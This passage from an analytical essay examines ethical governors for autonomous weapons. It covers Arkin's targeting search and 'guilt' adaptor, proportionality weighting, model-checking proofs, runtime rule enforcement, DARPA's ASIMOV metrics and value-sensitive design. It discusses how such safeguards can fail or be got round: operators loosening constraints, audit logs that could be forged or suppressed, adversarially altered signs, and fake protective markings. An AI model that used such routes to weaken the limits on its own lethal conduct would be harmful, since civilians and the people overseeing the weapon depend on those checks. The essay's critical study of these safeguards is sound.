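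Whether using the bomb in the convoy scenario breaches the duty of precaution is debatable. What counts as feasible depends partly on military needs, so a commander could reasonably argue that a missile with a 20% chance of stopping the convoy is no substitute for a bomb with a 90% chance. Even firing all four Hellfires would raise the chance to only about 59%, assuming each missile's chance is independent.

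The fault is clearer when two weapons are nearly equal in effectiveness. If a smaller bomb had an 85% chance of success and would leave the taxi untouched, the duty of precaution would very probably require the attackers to use it. The prototype would drop the larger bomb, because that bomb is slightly more effective and its harm is acceptable.

Programmers could fix this fairly easily by having the search go through every weapon, exclude those whose chance of success falls below a minimum the commander sets, and choose the least harmful of the rest. The commander would still have to decide how much effectiveness to give up for the safety of civilians.

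Arkin's moral principle supports this repair. The traditional doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, provided they are proportionate. The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a stricter version, which Arkin calls the principle of double intention, that also requires the attacker to try to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner say in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that the governor's targeting calculations embody this principle, but the search applies it when choosing a position and not when choosing a weapon.

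Arkin, Wagner and colleagues still use the convoy as a test case in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, work funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They propose simulating many variants of such a mission and giving the weapon a readiness score. The score combines a number for legal compliance, with 0 for an illegal use and 1 for the legal minimum, and optional letters for conduct "above and beyond" the law. One of the letters stands for double intention. Classifying double intention as an extra understates the law, since the duty of precaution already requires feasible reductions in civilian harm, and only restraint beyond what is feasible could exceed that duty.

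### Simulated guilt

The weapon search relies on a forecast of the damage, which can be wrong. Arkin's team therefore designed a second component, the ethical adaptor, which takes weapons away from a robot after its attacks do more harm than predicted. The adaptor tracks a single variable called guilt. Arkin and colleagues make clear that the name does not imply that the robot feels anything.

After each attack, the robot estimates the harm it did, using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and other intelligence. It then compares this with its forecast for each type of harm: noncombatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. Guilt increases when

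*d*<sub>actual</sub> − *d*<sub>expected</sub> > *t*

where *t* is the margin of error allowed for that type. If *t* is zero for noncombatants, one unforeseen casualty is enough. Operators can also increase the variable by criticising the robot's conduct.

The size of the increase comes from a formula that the team adapted from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

Guilt = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

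Here *θ* is a threshold that people set for the robot before the mission, and *β* is the weighted sum of the harms plus an adjustment based on operators' input. The factor *a* falls from 1 for low military necessity to 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. In the test, noncombatant casualties had a weight of 1, but those beyond what military necessity allowed had a weight of 50. Excess damage to buildings had a weight of 25. Friendly casualties had an infinite weight, so a single one would disarm the robot.

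Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. Once the total passes a threshold, the robot loses that class for the rest of the mission. At the top of the scale it loses all of them:

IF *V*<sub>guilt</sub> > Max<sub>guilt</sub> THEN *P*<sub>ethical</sub> = ∅

The robot may no longer use lethal force, but it can stay in the field for reconnaissance. Its guilt level never falls during a mission, and its weapons stay off until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission afterwards.

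In the test run, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfires and a chain gun. The maximum guilt is 100 and the mission's importance is medium. The helicopter bombs an enemy unit, having forecast no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find that two noncombatants have died, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged civilian building nearby. The adaptor treats each error as an underestimate of one step, from no damage to low damage, and calculates

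0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

Guilt now exceeds the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires and again causes more civilian casualties than estimated. Guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables every weapon.

The two deaths themselves contributed 1.5 of the 57.75 points. Exceeding the permitted level of casualties added 37.5, and the damaged building added 18.75. If the helicopter had correctly forecast two deaths and the table had permitted them, its own assessment would have added no guilt. The adaptor penalises bad forecasts but does not limit how many civilians a robot may kill if it predicts their deaths correctly.

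The factor for importance also means that military necessity counts twice. High necessity lets the governor accept more harm before the attack, then reduces the penalty if the attack causes more harm than the governor accepted. The same deaths and damage would have added 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. Arkin's team chose the weights arbitrarily and offered them only as placeholders, but any real system would need weights of some kind.

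The adaptor's main merit is that it can only make the robot less destructive. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan call it the only adaptive component in the ethical part of the design. They would let it propose new constraints after a mission, but the robot could adopt them only between missions and after explaining them to the operator. This avoids the danger of a robot rewriting its own rules during a battle.

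However, the guilt mechanism works only if somebody discovers the harm. In the test, soldiers on the ground found the dead. A drone alone above the road might not see bodies inside a collapsed house, and deaths that nobody reports add no guilt. Mistaken identity is even harder to detect, because a robot that has mistaken a cleaner for a gunman will record the cleaner's death as a success. Taking away the robot's bombs would reduce the number of people each mistake kills, but the robot would keep making the same mistakes.

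### Can a program weigh lives against military advantage?

The damage table and the guilt factor both weigh civilian deaths against military importance, which critics say no program can do properly. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) surveys attempts to build ethical behaviour into machines and concludes that proportionality is fundamentally difficult to assess and to turn into constraints. Nallur judges that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response was proportional.

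As the road example showed, even a drone with perfect sensors needs a person to supply the standard. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so someone must decide how much advantage justifies a given number of deaths, which no sensor can measure. On this view, the robot never judges proportionality itself, because it only applies a choice that someone made earlier without seeing the case.

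A numerical value for military advantage still depends on how the modellers define advantage. In the simulation in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, the value fell well below zero, partly because the model ties advantage to the authority delegated within the team. A different definition could have led to a different verdict on the same operation.

Defenders of the governor can reply that its table needs no common unit for lives and military advantage. The table only ranks targets by importance and harms by severity, then marks which combinations are acceptable. Much of the search only compares the harm from different release positions for the same target. Some cases are also easy to judge without an exchange rate. For example, almost everyone would call it excessive to destroy a full apartment building to stop one truck on its way to a rest area. But the table also needs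 an entry for every case between the easy ones, and critics say nobody can reduce the judgment those cases require to a rule.

Another reply is that commanders judge proportionality all the time without such a scale. Programmers could start from the civilian harm that armed forces already accept. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of language models' targeting decisions, draws on military practice for its thresholds of acceptable civilian harm. Such thresholds are usable, but armed forces may tolerate more harm than they can justify.

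Heller (2023) shares Arkin's expectation that machines will come to obey the law better than soldiers do, and adds that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. On proportionality, this argument favours the table for its consistency. An officer who has just lost a friend may accept more civilian deaths than he would have the day before, while the table's entries stay the same. But consistency helps only if the entries are right, because every robot that used the table would repeat any error in it.

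Limiting where robots fight avoids much of the problem. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific, restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, although he still finds something ethically troubling about it. Where an attack endangers no civilians or civilian property, the expected collateral damage is zero, so there is no civilian harm to weigh. Restricting robots to such places is probably the best practical answer, but it avoids the harder cases, where an attack could harm civilians.

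The remaining dispute is about when people should weigh lives against advantage. In Arkin's design, they do so before the mission, by filling in the table and rating the targets. Critics doubt that anyone can do this in advance for whole categories of attack. The road example partly supports both sides. If a car full of children pulls out beside the truck, the governor can respond, because it recalculates the expected harm for every attack it considers. If the enemy calls off the assault and the truck no longer matters much, the governor keeps using the old necessity level until someone changes it.

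The legal rule is little help to the person filling in the table. A sample question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on military rules, concerns an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" military advantage. The reference answer restates the duties of proportionality and precaution without settling whether 15 casualties would be excessive. A language model could therefore answer correctly without being able to make that judgment.

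### Weights from information theory

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose calculating the weights from data. They are mainly concerned with testing, where a commander cannot judge every ethical choice in thousands of simulated battles. They want the commander to approve the measures beforehand, the computer to weight the considerations during the runs, and the commander to choose among the final options. They add that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire.

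The method scores each option on several attributes in many simulated situations. It uses the average scores to compare the options and the variance of the scores (how widely they spread) to set the weights. The idea is that an attribute whose score hardly changes tells the decision-maker little. For option *m* and attribute *r*, the calculation starts with each option's share of the attribute's total variance:

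*p*(*m*,*r*) = variance of *r* under *m* ÷ total variance of *r* across all options

Akay and colleagues then try three ways of turning these shares into weights. The first divides the entropy of each attribute's shares, *E*(*r*) = −Σ *p* log *p*, by the total for all attributes. Entropy here measures how evenly the variance is spread across the options. The second measures how far the shares diverge from an expert's prior estimates, *q*, using Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), and gives more weight to attributes with more divergence. The third takes each attribute's entropy and subtracts 1 − *E* for every other attribute.

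Their example ranks two scenarios by how favourable they are for using an autonomous weapon against a light armoured force. The two attributes are "force protection", which represents military advantage, and "proportionality", which represents how ethically permissible an attack is. In scenario 1, force protection has a mean of 15 and a variance of 7, and proportionality has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. In scenario 2, force protection has a mean of 8 and a variance of 2.5, and proportionality has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. The figures come from 1,200 samples drawn from a distribution used in place of a real simulator.

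| Source of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Score, scenario 1 | Score, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Divergence from the expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Entropy adjusted for the other attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Scenario 1 ranks first under both methods that use only data, but scenario 2 ranks first once the expert's estimates are added. Akay and colleagues take this to show that human judgment is important, but the formulas have more basic problems.

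The entropy method gives the most weight to attributes whose variance is spread evenly across the options, because entropy is highest for those attributes. Akay and colleagues argue that they deserve less weight. If the two weights in their example were swapped, the scores would be nearly equal, at 9.11 and 9.07. With only two attributes, the adjusted method always produces equal weights because the formula reduces to *E*<sub>1</sub> + *E*<sub>2</sub> − 1 for both, so the 0.50 in the table does not depend on the simulation results.

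Proportionality received a weight of 0.93 because the expert disagreed with the simulation about how proportionality's variance was distributed. If the expert had agreed exactly, the divergence would have been zero, and so would the weight. The expert's input therefore does not express how much proportionality matters.

Even with better formulas, variance would be a poor guide to moral importance. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties stay high in every scenario, they should receive less weight because they vary so little. That is reasonable for choosing between equally deadly options but dangerous for deciding whether to attack at all, since high casualties under every option may be a reason to choose none of them.

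Adding up weighted scores also changes the legal test. Proportionality already compares civilian harm with military advantage, so weighing it against force protection counts the advantage twice. Adding the scores also lets a large enough advantage make up for a poor proportionality score, even though the law forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The example cannot show how this would affect civilians, because the weapon's sensors and intelligence detect none in the area.

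The proposal therefore leaves the objection about lives and military advantage unanswered. Akay and colleagues assume that acceptable measures of the ethical attributes already exist, and that a decision-maker has approved them so that the size of each score reflects its importance. Whoever builds those measures must decide how to weigh lives against military advantage before any simulation runs.

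## Proving and enforcing that a robot keeps its rules

Arkin's team tested the governor on simulated missions. Such tests show only how software behaves in the cases tested, and a drone over a real road would meet many others. Later researchers have looked for stronger assurance. Some prove before a mission that the software cannot break its rules, while others add a separate program that corrects the robot as it operates.

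### What a model checker can prove

A model checker is a program that tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of another program, or of a simplified model of it. Suppose the governor's first three checks depend on 20 true-or-false assertions, such as whether the target is inside the kill zone. These have 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, combinations, and a computer can try them all. If none of them leads to an attack while a prohibition applies, the engineers have proved that this part of the software never allows a prohibited attack, which no number of sample missions could establish.

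*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies the technique to a robot with a "consequence engine". The engine simulates each action open to the robot, scores the outcome for the robot and the people nearby, and keeps only the least harmful actions. It can make the robot break an ordinary rule to prevent something worse, whereas Arkin's governor can only block or change an attack. If a person is walking towards a hole, a collision with the robot scores 4 and a fall scores 10, so the robot may bump into the person to prevent the fall.

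Winfield's group had already built such a robot and tested it with other small robots standing in for people. When one "human" was in danger, the robot saved it every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

To get a proof, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the system in software on a grid of five squares by five, because the checker needed a finite number of situations. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two people started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell in, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and the person. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved a narrower property for each person *h*:

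Always: if *B*(danger to *h*) AND *B*(safe path to *h*), then never *B*(*h* in the hole)

Here *B* means that the robot "believes" something, or that its software has stored it as a fact. Even this result depended partly on the layout. When both people moved at once, the robot could have saved only one, but in every such run the hole cut it off from the second person, so the rule did not apply. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen its first move in another way.

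*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a later system that handles emergencies on unmanned aircraft and is closer to a weapon's governor. Planning software proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as obeying the rules of the air or not colliding with people. ETHAN then chooses a plan according to a fixed ranking. Model checking showed that it chooses a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse.

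### Why the proof stops at the robot's beliefs

All these proofs start from facts that the software has already stored. Suppose engineers prove that a drone never fires at anyone it has classified as surrendering. If its recognition software mistakes raised hands for a raised rifle, the drone can fire and the proof will still be correct. Dennis and Fisher found that the systems they surveyed either gathered facts in very simple ways or were given them, as in Arkin's cemetery test. They called this part of the field "particularly under-explored".

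Engineers cannot easily extend the proof to the recognition software. They would have to define surrender precisely in terms of the pixels in an image, and they use a trained network largely because such a definition is so hard to write. Instead, they can measure how often the network is wrong. Dennis and colleagues also ran their model through a probabilistic checker, which calculates how likely each outcome is. The same method could calculate the probability of an unlawful shot from the network's error rate in recognising surrender, but only if somebody had measured that rate in realistic conditions.

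The proof also covers only the properties that someone has specified. The top level of Arkin's damage table has no ceiling on civilian harm, and a model checker would find this flaw at once if an engineer had it check that every level has one. Without that check, it would confirm that the governor applies the table correctly and miss the flaw.

### The undecidability argument

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, argue that some moral problems cannot be solved by any program, even one with all the facts. In their example, an engineer suspected of sabotage delivers the control software for a railway switch. A robot guard must release her if the software can never send a trolley into workers on a closed track, and must hold her if it can. The robot has the source code and the software is deterministic, so a right answer exists, but no algorithm can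 find it for every program she might deliver.

The proof rests on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program *A* could always do this. Another program, *A*′, could then take any program's code and use *A* to determine whether that program stops when given its own code as input. *A*′ is written to run for ever if the result is yes and to stop if it is no. When *A*′ is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what *A* determined. This contradicts the assumption that *A* is always correct, so *A* cannot exist.

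No general method can determine whether the railway software ever reaches the instruction that diverts the trolley, either, even if the software is guaranteed to finish quickly. A saboteur could write a program that simulates another program for as many steps as its own input is long, and diverts the trolley only if the other program has stopped by then. The saboteur's program finishes quickly on every input, but nobody can rule out the diversion without knowing whether the other program ever stops.

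Englert and colleagues use this result to argue against the idea that engineers can simply program the laws of war into weapons. But the theorem only rules out a single method that works on every program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, and they can restrict themselves to programs that are easy to check. Englert and colleagues note that a program without certain kinds of loop will always stop. A governor doesn't need open-ended loops, because it runs through a fixed list of rules and weapons and evaluates a limited number of true-or-false facts. The number of cases is therefore finite, as it was on the five-by-five grid.

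An armed force can also refuse any software whose safety the supplier cannot prove. The robot guard cannot do the same, because detaining an honest engineer wrongs her, while rejecting a safe program only wastes time and money. The argument is therefore weak against a simple governor, but stronger against a weapon that rewrites its own software in the field, because engineers cannot know in advance which program they need to check.

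### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces "SLEEC" rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) on a robot while it operates. People write the rules in structured English, and software translates them into a model that a computer can run. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions, such as whether a room is warmer than a set temperature. The model computes what the rules require, and a third component turns the result into tasks that override the robot's existing plans. Operators can replace the model while the robot is running.

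In the test scenario, a humanoid robot looks after diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Nine rules cover matters such as privacy, meals and exercise. One reads as follows.

| Clause | Condition | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| If | The patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Unless | The patient did too few repetitions | Encourage the patient |
| Unless | The robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask on its screen how to continue |
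| Unless | The exercises have caused a physical problem | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

An exception takes effect only if all the earlier ones apply too. If a patient finishes every repetition and is then in pain, this rule makes the robot show the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's other software.

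The same format could make a weapon kill people it should spare. Suppose a programmer told the drone above the road to "attack a troop truck, unless it is near houses, in which case use a smaller warhead, unless the soldiers are surrendering, in which case hold fire." The drone would spare surrendering soldiers only if they were near houses, so it would attack soldiers surrendering on the open road. Arkin's governor avoids this mistake because each of its prohibitions can block an attack by itself.

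De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the system responded as the rules required in every one. The average delay was 76 milliseconds, in which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover about two metres. Evaluating the rules took less than two milliseconds of that, although the time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The tests supplied the conditions directly instead of using the robot's own perception. The enforcement software ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi, and radio jamming would break that connection. In a further demonstration, a real humanoid robot followed the exercise rule, but without its time limits.

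Researchers have also adapted the governor for civilian use. Dennis and Fisher report that Arkin later adapted it to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robots that handle objects, combining learned risk estimates with explicit rules.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, describes a legal architecture that would extend enforcement to the military chain of command. A defence ministry would register each autonomous system and name an officer accountable for it. Officers would approve the rules of engagement and the mission plan as documents that pair ordinary text with machine-readable clauses. Before each action, a component called the "legal interlock" would check the clauses and allow the action, deny it or refer it to a commander.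 If retraining changed the system's behaviour after its legal review, the system would no longer match its registered version and could lose its authority to act.

Under the proposal, if the robot lost radio contact, an onboard chip would keep applying the last clauses it received, and the authority to act would lapse once the mission exceeded its set area or period. These limits would improve on Arkin's prototype, which keeps using old orders until someone changes them. They would not help if the facts changed within the permitted period. The paper leaves judgments of distinction and proportionality to commanders and legal officers.

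None of this work on proof and enforcement has involved a real weapon. The proofs concern simulated people near a hole and unmanned aircraft avoiding collisions, and the SLEEC system ran on care tasks. *Law at the Speed of AI* uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its military example and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. Simulations comparing AI agents with and without the paper's controls were still running when it appeared.

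### Blocking only clearly unlawful attacks

A governor with fewer rules is easier to check. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose "minimally-just" AI, which would block only attacks on people and things that the law plainly protects. People would select the target, as they do with existing guided weapons. The weapon would look for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and signs of surrender, and would switch to a preset fail-safe action if one unexpectedly appeared in the target area. Galliott and Scholz contrast this with Arkin's "maximally-just" governor, which also has to reason about proportionality and rules of engagement.

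The main advantage of this design is that its mistakes are less dangerous, because they don't start attacks that nobody ordered. If the software misses a red cross on a roof, the missile hits what it would have hit without the software. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, the attacker loses a strike. However, commanders might come to rely on the software and check targets less carefully. Galliott and Scholz raise a similar worry about more complex systems, but it also applies to their own.

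An enemy could also paint red crosses on its own vehicles. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is unlawful, that the Red Cross could help to identify false markings, and that the weapon reacts only to protected objects the planners did not expect. However, planners who knowingly targeted a hospital could presumably mark it as expected, and the weapon would then not react. Markings that people would not notice can also fool software. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs so that image software classified every one as a speed-limit sign. A second team tested a more complete recognition system on the same kind of signs, and it identified them all correctly. Galliott and Scholz consider a universal trick unlikely outside the laboratory but call for more research. They also want states to share the code and images so that others can find weaknesses.

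The design would do little to protect the families on the road, whose trucks carry no protected symbol, or the people in the taxi beside the convoy. It is a safeguard for weapons when people choose the targets, and it doesn't settle how an autonomous weapon should choose its own.

Some of these ideas are used in a military product. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian tool for evaluating targets. It identifies people and objects that soldiers may not attack, and is meant to reduce operators' workload and improve compliance with the law.

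### What ASIMOV set out to measure

An armed force would need to know how well any of these safeguards work before deploying them. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. It does not build weapons or the algorithms that control them. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes it as a 24-month programme in two phases. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the outset, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

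The most detailed result probably comes from Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*. They credit DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but several of them work for Kitware, one of the seven contractors. Others work for Duality, a simulation company that announced it was working with Kitware on the programme (Duality AI, 2025). The University of New South Wales, another contractor, produced the weighting method that Akay and colleagues tried on a fictional battle.

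REBAR breaks down five broad principles, such as reliability and traceability, into 135 things that a simulator can record. Each has a difficulty from 0 to 100 that depends on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. The easiest condition determines the difficulty, so a drone that finds a vehicle in thick fog but from a very low altitude earns little credit. The drone receives a score for the difficulty of what it achieved and a "confidence" figure for how often it succeeded.

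The score is misleading by itself. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone completes tasks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and its overall score is the lowest of these, 30, with 100% confidence. In a second run it fails the easiest task, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67%. Its average score over both runs is 40, whereas a drone that passed every task in both runs would have scored 30. Diller and colleagues wanted to track successes and failures separately, but a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the worse drone. Also, much of the "ethical difficulty" in their examples is really difficulty in seeing.

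In Diller and colleagues' experiment, a simulated drone searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations that varied how well the targets were hidden and how many civilians were nearby. It classified civilians and enemy forces well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. Their listed conditions for engaging a target cover certainty, repeated sightings and consistent labels, but not bystanders. The drone probably failed because it lacked a rule about bystanders, which a governor could supply.

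### Who wants the governor to work?

All these methods assume that the people in charge of the rules want the robot to keep them. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Andreas Matthias objects that the comparison with a steam engine's governor hides a conflict of interest. The engine's owner wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast can wreck itself. A weapon's governor mainly protects other people and blocks strikes the operator may want, so the operator may gain by loosening it. Matthias concludes that this conflict makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design.

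A commander could loosen the governor without tampering with its code, by lowering the certainty required for a target from 0.95 to 0.80, raising a convoy's priority from 2 to 5, or marking a constraint as inactive. A model checker's proof would still hold after all three changes, because it shows only that the software follows whatever rules and settings people enter.

Matthias's conclusion is too strong, since armed forces have their own reasons for restraint. They can lose allies over unlawful strikes, and their commanders may face prosecution. A governor can also stop a drone from attacking its own side. But these reasons may do little to restrain a unit under fire or a government that expects no consequences, so the replies to Matthias depend on limiting what any one person can change.

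One safeguard is legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Galliott and Scholz point to the official 1987 commentary, which extends this duty to existing weapons after a change that alters their function. If reviewers counted loosening a robot's constraints as such a change, they could catch it before the weapon returned to service. They would be less likely to catch a setting that a commander changed overnight. States also review their own weapons and choose their own methods.

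A log can record who changed a rule during operations, when, and on whose authority, which may deter an officer who expects an independent investigator to read it. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that the component producing the records could forge or suppress them. It also acknowledges that a log can show that an officer approved an action but cannot make the officer think about it first.

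Armed forces can also split the authority to change the rules. Arkin's two-key rule does this for the laws of war, but not for the current mission's orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes letting a force designate kinds of attack that several officers must approve through separately administered interlocks, so that one compromised component could not authorise them. These arrangements protect well against a single reckless operator, but much less well when all the key-holders serve under the same commander and want the same strike. Giving one key to an outside body would reduce that problem, but armed forces are unlikely to accept an outsider's veto over their rules in wartime.

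## How value-sensitive design is applied to weapons

Engineers choose a robot's cameras, warhead and flying time before disputes arise about who may change its rules, and those choices limit what any rule can achieve. Value-sensitive design is a method for examining such choices early, while they are still cheap to change. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing it in the 1990s for computer systems, and other researchers later applied it to weapons.

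### Why the method treats technology as value-laden

In a primer on value-sensitive design for autonomous weapons, Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) questions whether a weapon can still be considered neither good nor bad in itself when no person decides whom it kills. That view, expressed in the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people", holds that only a weapon's use can be good or bad.

Value-sensitive design rejects the view that technology is neutral. Friedman, Kahn and Borning argue in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* that a device's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, but that its use depends on what people want from it. A screwdriver is good for turning screws and can also dig up weeds, but it works poorly as a ladle. They define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, from clean air to morning tea, although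 the method gives most attention to moral values.

A gun's design can favour one person's safety over another's. On an M16 rifle, the shooter has to move a lever from "safe" before firing. Glock pistols have the safety in the trigger, so pulling the trigger releases it. Boshuijzen-van Burken points out that the trigger safety protects the shooter and bystanders from accidental shots, but removes a short delay that might have saved the person being aimed at.

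Designers therefore have to ask whose values count. Friedman and colleagues distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a technology or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who never use it but are affected by it. They say designers often forget the second group. Medical record systems, for example, have served hospitals and insurers better than they have protected patients' privacy. Since almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, they suggest giving priority to people who are strongly affected and to large groups that are somewhat affected. Advocates should represent people who cannot speak for themselves.

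In the road example, the drone's operator and commander are direct stakeholders. The families in the trucks are indirect stakeholders and are among the people most strongly affected. The enemy soldiers in the other trucks are also indirect stakeholders, but the method has no rule for how much weight designers should give to people the weapon is meant to kill.

### Three investigations, repeated in cycles

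Value-sensitive design uses three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers identify the stakeholders, work out how the technology could help or harm them, define the values at stake and look for conflicts. In the empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, experiments and observation to learn what people value and how they behave, which may differ from what they say. In the technical investigation, they examine how existing technology supports or hinders those values, or design something that supports them better. Designers can revisit each investigation in light of what they learn from the others.

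Friedman's own project on web cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, went through a whole design cycle. Her team began by dividing informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then examined five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer and found that in 1999, as in 1995, both browsers accepted every cookie by default. The team rebuilt the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived. Trials showed that too many requests for consent would make people accept or refuse by rote, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its definition of consent.

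The sixth criterion would matter for weapons too. Designers might try to protect civilians by having an operator approve every strike. But if a drone sends forty requests an hour, the operator may start approving them without considering them, and the approval step will no longer protect civilians. Designers could discover this by testing the system with operators, but not by checking whether the approval button works.

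### From a value to a requirement

"Protect civilians" is too vague for an engineer to implement. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a "values hierarchy" that places norms between values and technical requirements. A norm states what respecting a value involves, and a requirement states what the device needs to comply with the norm. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, explains that norms can be commands or prohibitions. Arkin's constraints can also be either. A first attempt at a hierarchy for the drone above the road might look like this.

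| Level | Entry | What the designers had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Protection of civilians | That sparing families matters more than stopping every troop truck |
| Norm | Attack a truck only if the software is at least 0.95 certain that it is carrying soldiers | How much certainty is enough |
| Requirement | A camera that shows the people in the back of a truck clearly enough to reach that certainty | The height and weather in which the camera has to work |
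| Requirement | Hold fire by default if certainty is below 0.95 or something blocks the view | How many troop trucks the force will let pass |

The designers then test the drone on the traffic mix from the earlier calculation. About a third of the trucks it clears for attack are carrying families, so the norm does not protect civilians even though the drone meets its requirements.

The designers go back and write a norm about results, which requires that at most one in twenty of the trucks cleared for attack be carrying a family. If the drone still recognises 95 of the 100 troop trucks, it can wrongly clear only five of the 900 family trucks, or about 0.6%. To meet that limit, the drone would need a much better camera or better software. Raising the threshold for clearing a truck might also be enough on its own, but more troop trucks would escape.

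The figure of one in twenty does not follow from the value. IoF2020 notes that the steps between levels are not deductive, so people who agree on a value can disagree about the norm. The people on the road might be horrified by five attacks on families for every thousand trucks, and might want the drone to stay away from any road that refugees use. That would require mapped boundaries and up-to-date reports on where refugees are moving, but not necessarily a better camera. The hierarchy does not settle this disagreement, but it lets critics see exactly which decision they are disputing.

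Better technology can sometimes ease a conflict between values. Friedman and colleagues advise treating conflicts as limits on the range of designs rather than as either-or choices. Boshuijzen-van Burken cites the similar view that such conflicts can drive innovation. A camera that tells the two kinds of truck apart more reliably would help both the families and the soldiers whom the enemy's reinforcements would attack. Some conflicts would remain. For example, a drone that flies lower for a clearer view is easier to shoot down.

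### The Tactical Tomahawk and its operators

In 2006 the engineer Mary Cummings published a case study that applied the three investigations to the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. She intended it partly to show how engineering students could be taught ethics within their technical work. Of the values on Friedman's list, she considered human welfare the most important for weapons, alongside accountability and informed consent. She used the legal principles of distinction and proportionality to specify what human welfare means for a weapon.

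Cummings's design problem was the interface that operators use to redirect missiles in flight. Redirection added a human decision that earlier missiles had not required, and the designers had to determine how much of it to automate. Software that recommends one missile for a new target saves time, but operators may accept the recommendation without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. In a companion article, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings warns that decision-support software is particularly vulnerable to ethical problems of this kind.

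The Tomahawk study shows that value-sensitive design can address a specific engineering choice about a weapon. It is less informative about autonomous weapons, because a person still chose the targets. The study examined how a screen should support that person's judgment, whereas the designers of an autonomous drone have to decide what will replace that judgment.

### Umbrello's proposal: the laws of war as design requirements

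Umbrello (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proposes using value-sensitive design for weapons that select their own targets. He starts from the fact that several states are already developing such weapons. He suggests that designers take the laws of war and the rules of engagement as their requirements, instead of programming a complete moral theory. In the conceptual investigation, they would identify the values of "primarily military stakeholders" and begin turning those values into requirements. In the empirical investigation, they would study manufacturing practices, existing regulations and methods of testing.

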